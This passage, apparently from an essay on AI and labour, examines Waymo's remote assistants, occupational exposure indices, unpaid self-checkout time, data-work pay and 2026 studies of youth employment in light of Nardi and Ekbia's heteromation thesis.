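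Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars. The fleet includes cars that were parked or charging, so each assistant must have covered fewer cars on the road. A better comparison uses the company's weekly totals of more than 400,000 rides and four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, while a human taxi driver works for the whole ride.

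In a letter to Senator Edward Markey sent the same day, Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that the software resolves most requests before an assistant answers. Neither Waymo nor the six other companies Markey asked disclosed the number of requests, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how often Waymo's cars request help, although they can calculate how many assistants the company has per car.

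A power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they wait for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars handled the outage for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., assistants received far more requests than usual and fell behind, so some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended rides about an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

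Not all of those stops involved dark traffic lights, and Waymo maintains that a car didn't necessarily need the help it received. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Still, the episode is strong evidence that the service as a whole depended on its assistants in unusual conditions. Such dependence can shrink, though. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark an area as blacked out, so the cars send fewer questions.

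Markey's office cites an incident from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their software would reject unsafe advice.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, through outside contractors. This resembles the outsourcing of data work, although location alone doesn't show that Waymo underpays them. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, employs all of its assistants in the United States. Interiano (2026) reports in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that they are eligible for bonuses, company shares and benefits, and that some used to be Aurora's own vehicle operators. This rare documented case of people moving from driving vehicles to assisting automated ones supports the claim that heteromation draws displaced workers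 back in, but these workers returned on much better terms than Nardi and Ekbia describe.

Waymo's letter describes assistants as a small portion of the staff who support its fleet, alongside mechanics, electricians, security guards and the people who get the cars ready for passengers. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about what passengers leave in the back seat. A taxi driver would once have cleaned up that mess between fares, but now that Waymo has automated the driving, people at a depot do it.

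DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 467 assistants on duty. With 70, each would have to cover about 286 cars. The company expects requests per mile to keep falling, but its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the service spreads, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The number of assistants could easily grow while the work per ride shrinks. Even 467 assistants would be far fewer than the drivers 20,000 ordinary taxis would need.

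## What figures on jobs, pay and time show and leave out

National statistics can show how common something is, which field studies can't. But statisticians have to decide in advance whom to count, and most figures in the debate over AI and jobs cover only people with an occupation and a wage, so they leave out the work shoppers do when they scan their own groceries. A freelancer who labels images may appear in one survey but not another.

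### How researchers build an exposure forecast

An exposure forecast estimates the share of each occupation's work that machines could do. Researchers split occupations into tasks, score each task by how well a machine could do it, and add up the scores. People often read the result as a forecast of job losses.

A good current example is the International Labour Organization's index for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, started from the 29,753 tasks in Poland's classification of occupations and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks from 1,640 workers. Experts then discussed the scores over several rounds, and the team built an AI assistant to predict scores for tasks in the international classification.

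According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which reuses the results, the index has 3,265 task entries covering 427 of the 436 occupations in the classification, and an occupation's score is the mean of its tasks' scores. The mean doesn't show how much those scores vary. Suppose one job has two tasks scoring 0.9 and two scoring 0.1, while all four tasks in another job score 0.5. Both jobs average 0.5, but a machine could take over half the tasks in the first and perhaps none in the second. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore consider the variation as well as the mean when they sort exposed occupations into four levels. A simple mean also gives every task the same weight, regardless of how much time it takes.

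The last step is to count the people in each occupation, which the team did using labor force surveys from more than 140 countries, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) puts about 25% of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% in the highest category. The share with some exposure ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in rich ones, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. Few jobs consist entirely of tasks that generative AI could automate, so the index gives little support to predictions that a quarter of jobs will disappear.

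Earlier forecasts also became less dramatic once researchers accounted for the variety of tasks within an occupation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn that took this approach and put the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 9–14% across rich countries.

Many American researchers use a different score, based on time. A task scores 1 if a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time it takes by at least half, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report average scores from 0.069 for construction and extraction occupations to 0.741 for computer and mathematical ones. The score comes closer to what Nardi and Ekbia want to know, but it covers only the worker's time. If a chatbot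 halves the time a clerk spends on each complaint but customers spend longer explaining the problem, the task still gets a high score.

Like the McKinsey estimate, the two scores don't show whether employers will buy the machine, what the remaining work will pay, or how much unpaid work the machine will create.

### Paid hours and everyone's hours

An invented example shows how much unpaid time can matter. A supermarket uses 10 hours of cashiers' time to sell $1,000 worth of groceries. It then installs self-checkouts and uses 2 hours of an attendant's time instead. Sales stay the same, but customers spend extra time scanning and packing. The table compares the old arrangement with two possible results and leaves out the time customers already spent at the checkout.

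| | Cashiers | Self-checkout, slow customers | Self-checkout, fast customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra customer hours | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Total hours | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Sales per paid hour | $100 | $500 | $500 |
| Sales per hour of all human time | $100 | $71 | $200 |

In both versions, sales per paid hour rise fivefold because paid time falls from 10 hours to 2. With slow customers, the same groceries take 14 hours of paid and extra customer time combined, so sales per hour of combined time fall by 29%. With fast customers, combined time halves. It stays at 10 hours if customers spend 8 extra hours.

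This treats an hour of a customer's time as equal to an hour of a cashier's, which isn't obviously right. Some people prefer scanning to standing in line, and someone in no hurry may hardly notice the extra minutes. If a customer's hour counts for half as much, the break-even point rises to 16 hours, and even the slow version saves time on balance. But customers get less practice than cashiers, so they may well be slower at the same task.

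Who gains depends on whether the shop lowers its prices. If cashiers earn $15 an hour, the shop saves $120 in wages, minus the cost of the machines. If it passes the whole $120 on in lower prices, slow customers get $10 for each extra hour they spend and fast ones get $40. If prices don't change, both groups get nothing for their time, except perhaps a shorter line. The shop's accounts and the number of cashiers' jobs lost would be the same whether customers were slow or fast.

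Testing the thesis therefore requires measured hours, and time-use surveys are too coarse to supply them. In the American Time Use Survey, people describe what they did the day before, and coders put grocery shopping under a single heading, so choosing a melon and scanning it count as the same activity. A useful study would time customers from joining the line to leaving with their bags, at both staffed and self-service checkouts, and adjust for the size of the purchase. Shops could supply part of this data from the machines' records. Self-service plausibly moves work to customers, but without such measurements, the claim that it takes more of their time than it saves the shop is a guess.

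### Pay and numbers in microwork and data work

Pay is easier to measure, at least for workers who receive any. Nardi and Ekbia reported in 2017 that workers on Mechanical Turk earned about $2.00 an hour, and disagreed with economists who treated this as extra income. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues published much better evidence, from logs of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks on the site. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

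In the logs, the average client paid more than $11 an hour, but workers' pay was low partly because clients who paid less posted far more work. Workers also spent time searching for tasks, starting tasks they later abandoned, and doing tasks that clients then rejected. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, but this time was unpaid, so the hourly wage depends on whether researchers include it. These figures are old, and it would be wrong to quote $2 an hour as a current wage for data work.

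Pay today varies so much that a single average would hide the differences between groups of workers. Data workers in Kenya earned about $1.10 an hour in the ILO's 2022–23 surveys. The recruitment company Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts, including doctors and lawyers, working on AI projects, and that they earned over $85 an hour on average.

Even $85 an hour doesn't guarantee a good living. Mercor also said it paid more than $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that pays for about 17,600 hours of work, or an average of roughly 35 minutes a day for each of 30,000 people. Many of them presumably have other jobs, and a few may work full time while others wait for a project. A high hourly rate addresses Nardi and Ekbia's complaint about pay, but not their question about what will replace the security of an ordinary job.

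The number of data workers is much less certain than their pay. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people did gig work online. That estimate includes programmers, designers and translators as well as people who label images, but it leaves out data workers employed in outsourcing companies' offices. Without a better count, nobody can calculate what share of AI companies' profits depends on cheap labor.

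### Employment in 2026

The most detailed recent support for the job-loss account concerns young people in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They used the American task scores to sort occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

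The study's best-known figure, 19%, comes from comparing these two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026. That is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Reading this as a 19% loss of jobs nearly doubles the actual decline of about 11%, because about half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs.

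Older workers show no comparable gap, and employers reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer rather than by letting more go. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and McAfee revived the forecast of disappearing work in 2014, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now find no evidence of widespread job displacement.

AI probably caused some of the gap, but its share is unclear and could be small. Declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude model mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, which points to AI. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Frank and colleagues report that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations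 had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline isn't just a post-pandemic correction. They still call their results descriptive rather than causal.

The payroll records are poorly suited to measuring heteromated labor. The sample includes only full-time employees with earnings, has few firms with fewer than ten workers, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. It excludes both a part-time cashier who loses hours to a self-checkout and the customer who does the scanning. The records also can't show where a young programmer goes after failing to get a job. Someone who ends up labeling data as a freelancer and someone who returns to college both disappear from the sample, but only the first would support the claim that heteromation draws displaced people back in.

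A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC, covering more than 1,500 occupations, found a similar change in France. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference shrinks with age. But Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues add in *Generative AI*, a post for the bank, that fewer contracts are ending too, and that total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

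When hires and departures both fall, a company's headcount can stay about the same while it becomes much harder for a newcomer to get in. The French figures can show this, which a simple count of jobs would miss, but they can't show how many hours customers or outside data workers contribute to those companies. A decline in permanent hiring also doesn't show whether the people who missed out are unemployed, studying, or doing the same work on worse terms.

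Statistics Canada was more skeptical in November, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring figures can show such a decline but, like the French ones, they leave out people who contribute without being hired.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for AI's effect on unemployment using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, for June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase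 that summer.

This doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't get a job in software may take one in a less exposed occupation, where young people's employment has grown, and so be employed but earn less than they had hoped. Unlike payroll records, a household survey can include freelancers. But it counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work during the survey week as employed, even if they earned only $2 for that hour on Mechanical Turk. The survey can therefore include underpaid workers without showing that they are underpaid.

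Together, these studies show that there was no mass unemployment up to the summer of 2026. They give more support to a narrower worry about young people's first jobs. None of them measures the amount of unpaid and badly paid work, so they can't show whether AI has increased or reduced it.

### Unpaid time in economic statistics

The international rules for measuring national output exclude most services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking and cleaning, because this work has little direct connection to markets and no price that statisticians could use to value it. Including it would also turn almost every adult into a worker, so the unemployment rate would no longer measure how many people need a paid job.

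The first two reasons are weaker for self-checkouts than for cooking dinner. Customers scan groceries inside a shop as part of a sale, and the wage of the cashier who used to do it gives at least a rough price for the work. The third reason is good, because a government trying to help laid-off cashiers needs to know that they have no wage, even if they scan their own groceries every week. But it supports recording unpaid work separately, as some statistical agencies already do for housework, rather than ignoring it.

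Statisticians would still need a rule for what to include. In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid proposed counting an unpaid activity as work if the person could pay somebody else to do it. Scanning groceries and moderating a forum would count, but playing a game for fun would not, because paying someone else to play would defeat the purpose. The test would exclude some of Nardi and Ekbia's more doubtful examples and keep many of the stronger ones.

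Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, argues that the problem lies in standard economic theory as well as in missing data. The theory defines work as time that people give up for money, and leisure as all their other time. This definition does not distinguish a rich person's holiday from an unemployed person's afternoon. It would also count the supermarket customers' 12 extra hours as leisure.

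According to Spencer, economists writing about AI have recently begun to treat work as good in itself and to worry about people losing it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, for example, valued the skills and company that a job provides. Spencer thinks these economists neglect how harmful work can be, including the exploitative jobs behind AI systems, and have abandoned Keynes's hope that machines would give people more free time. If AI tends to preserve bad work instead of eliminating it, saving jobs is not enough. Spencer also wants economists to value work outside the formal labor market, such as caring for others.

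Spencer's criticism supports Nardi and Ekbia's complaint, but it doesn't establish what statisticians should measure. It is aimed mostly at theory and prominent books, and it applies less well to a payroll study whose limits are clear from its design. Spencer's argument about power is more useful. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want governments to steer technology toward better jobs, but Spencer objects that this would not change who owns it. Owners who decide which machines to buy can also decide which tasks to leave for workers or customers.

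A forecast that addressed Nardi and Ekbia's critique would begin with the same list of tasks as the ILO's. For each task that leaves an occupation, researchers would then record who does what remains of it (a colleague, a contractor abroad, the customer or nobody) and for how long. They would also record what those people earn, how long their contracts last, and whether they have sick pay or a pension. To find out whether displaced workers return to work on worse terms, they would have to follow the same people across jobs, perhaps through tax records, rather than compare the size of occupations.

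The forecast would also have to estimate how owners, workers and customers would share the savings. In 2016, Ekbia and Nardi suggested that designers ask "which social class benefits from this technology". An exposure score doesn't measure that, even for the invented supermarket. The $120 in saved wages would support the optimistic account if it lowered prices and customers spent only 3 extra hours, but it would support Nardi and Ekbia's critique if the owners kept the money and customers spent 12 extra hours.
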